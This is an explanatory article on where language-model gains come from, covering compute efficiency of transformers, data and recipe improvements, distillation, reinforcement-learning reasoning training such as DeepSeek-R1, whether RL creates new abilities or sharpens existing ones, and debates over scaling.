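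Much of the remaining gain seems to come from changes that save more compute at larger scales. A transformer's loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's, so its advantage grows. In the experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. If this trend is extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, switching from LSTMs to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Hoffmann's split between parameters and tokens cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. These multiply to a total saving of about 3,360 times. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total might be only 20 times.

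Most of this progress therefore required both a better method and more compute, so it can't be divided into a share for each, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. The size of the effect is uncertain because Gundlach's largest model had 29 million parameters and, as Epoch AI points out, the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested changes in data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. They trained models with every combination of seven model recipes and seven text collections, all published between 2019 and 2025. The newest text collection reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15 (1.57 per year for six years), less than the 44 obtained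 by multiplying the separate reductions.

The largest of these runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/32,000 of GPT-3's compute, and the scores come from ten fairly easy benchmarks. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which also have room for lower-quality text. This fits the earlier finding that a small model's limited storage is used for whatever lowers the loss most. Patel and Han also think the main benefit of the newer recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot measure.

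Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, can save even more. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, distilled from one with 671 billion, beat OpenAI's o1-mini at coding and mathematics. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation. But someone has to train the large model first, and the small model's training cost doesn't include that expense.

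### Reasoning models

The largest gains without extra parameters have come from training models to reason at length before they answer. Developers do this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) offers a fairly clean comparison, since the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its existing base model, V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone.

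For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded correct answers and the required format, and training then made each answer more or less probable according to

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 2 of the 16 answers are correct and the reward depends only on correctness, each correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38, so training strongly reinforces the two correct answers. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

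On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the share of problems solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both versions had the same number of parameters and the same pre-training, so neither model size nor pre-training can explain the difference.

Compute did increase, however, because reinforcement learning requires additional training and the answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens late in training, the score and answer length both jumped.

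Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tries to convert such gains into equivalent increases in pre-training compute. It estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several models and tests, the central estimate is about 10 times, within a range of 1 to 100. A comparison of two Claude models suggests that about half the gain came from reasoning training and half from longer reasoning at answer time. This assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed practically no improvement.

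### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A model whose score rises from 15.6% to 77.9% may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

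The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

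Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the trained version always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves only 5% of them, compared with 70% for the trained version. With 128 attempts, the base model solves 99.9%, while the trained version still solves 70%.

Oh and colleagues found the same pattern in agent tasks, which one might expect a base model to be unable to do at all. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they gave Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters 128 attempts at each task:

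| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Across 14 pairs of base and post-trained models and three benchmarks, extra attempts helped the base model more in 36 of 42 cases. This does not show that the base model solved more tasks, because a model that succeeds on its first attempt has less to gain from further ones. The post-trained models also had their optional reasoning mode turned off, so the comparison leaves out part of what developers train them to do.

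Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can produce solutions the base model almost never finds. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer on rules for rewriting strings of letters. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They rewarded the model only for correct final answers, and it learned to combine steps, for example by going straight from "bae" to "a".

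On the 32 hardest problems, the base model found no solution in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16. Imitating successful attempts worked less well because some of them contained invalid steps, which the model also learned. The team got a similar result with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that simplified logic circuits.

The test's length limit caused part of the difficulty. The hardest string problems needed more single steps than would fit into 256 tokens, so the base model might have solved some of them with a higher limit. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can create new shortcuts, but not that it makes unsolvable problems solvable.

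Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both sides can be right, because the effect depends on what the base model can already do:

| Can it do the separate steps? | Does it ever produce a whole solution? | Likely effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Makes the solution more reliable |
| Yes | Rarely or never | Teaches the combination, but only if some attempts succeed |
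| No | No | Little, until other training supplies the missing steps |

In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some models could do every step but did not improve during reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution and so never earned a reward. Giving them a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps beforehand was enough for them to start improving. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by choosing the order in which the model sees its training problems.

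Whether a model has gained a new ability or become more reliable at an old one also depends on how many attempts a tester allows. If errors are independent, a model that gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time completes the whole solution in 0.6% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 60% of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts such gains as new abilities, but someone willing to sample a thousand answers would say the model had the ability all along. The dispute over exact-match scores involves the same disagreement.

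### What scale still contributes

Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it in 0.01% of attempts has less than a 0.2% chance. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because base models had become good enough to earn some rewards. Better data can make a base model good enough, but so can more parameters.

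Direct comparisons favour larger models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters that were trained with the same reinforcement learning. The larger models learned faster and reached higher final performance, and the gap widened during training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also reports that larger models learn more from the same number of examples, but that each increase in size brings a smaller improvement.

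Larger base models may also contain more solutions than current post-training brings out. In Oh's WebShop test, the 31-billion-parameter base model overtook its post-trained version after about three attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter base model had not overtaken its post-trained version after 128 attempts.

Developers have also scaled up reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models only through post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. If so, OpenAI's best models improved for more than a year without a larger base model, though they used more compute for post-training and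 longer answers.

### Whether more scale will be enough

*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, argues that the race to scale up pre-training is not over. News outlets had run headlines in late 2024 declaring scaling dead, and the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which many people found disappointing, seemed to confirm them. GPT-5 did not use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to do so.

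Some prominent researchers doubt this will be enough. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2025 that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes both and explains what the doubters want instead.

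One of their main complaints is that current systems need far too much experience. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's driving system, which is not a language model, has covered more than 200 million miles. LeCun proposes a system that predicts a compressed description of what will happen next, without the unnecessary detail, instead of predicting each word or pixel. He hopes such a system could learn cause and effect from watching and acting, and then apply what it learned to new situations.

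The same article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and notes that language models can already complete many long and complicated tasks without supervision. The progress of 2026 is strong evidence against the idea that this approach had stopped producing gains by 2024. It does not refute LeCun's statement, which was about scaling alone, because developers have also changed the data and the training methods. It also does not contradict Sutskever, who expects large computers to remain necessary. Testing either view would require training a much larger model with the same kind of data and the same methods, and no company has a commercial reason to do so.

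Companies do run smaller tests of this kind. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that every leading developer regularly finds changes that save compute, usually by a factor of about 1.2 and occasionally by 10. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer tested every change to the pre-training recipe or data on a series of increasingly large models, with the same number of tokens per parameter, and calculated how much compute the old version would have needed to reach the same loss. The developer also limited the smaller models' supply of text, so that a change would not look good merely because fresh data was plentiful.

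Leading developers rarely publish such results, or even the size of their models. Outsiders often have to guess the training compute, and sometimes the base model. For example, SemiAnalysis says that o3 came from GPT-4o, while Epoch AI considers it very possible that it came from GPT-4.1 instead. Until developers disclose more, outsiders cannot cleanly separate how much of a new model's gains come from size, data, training method and answer-time compute.
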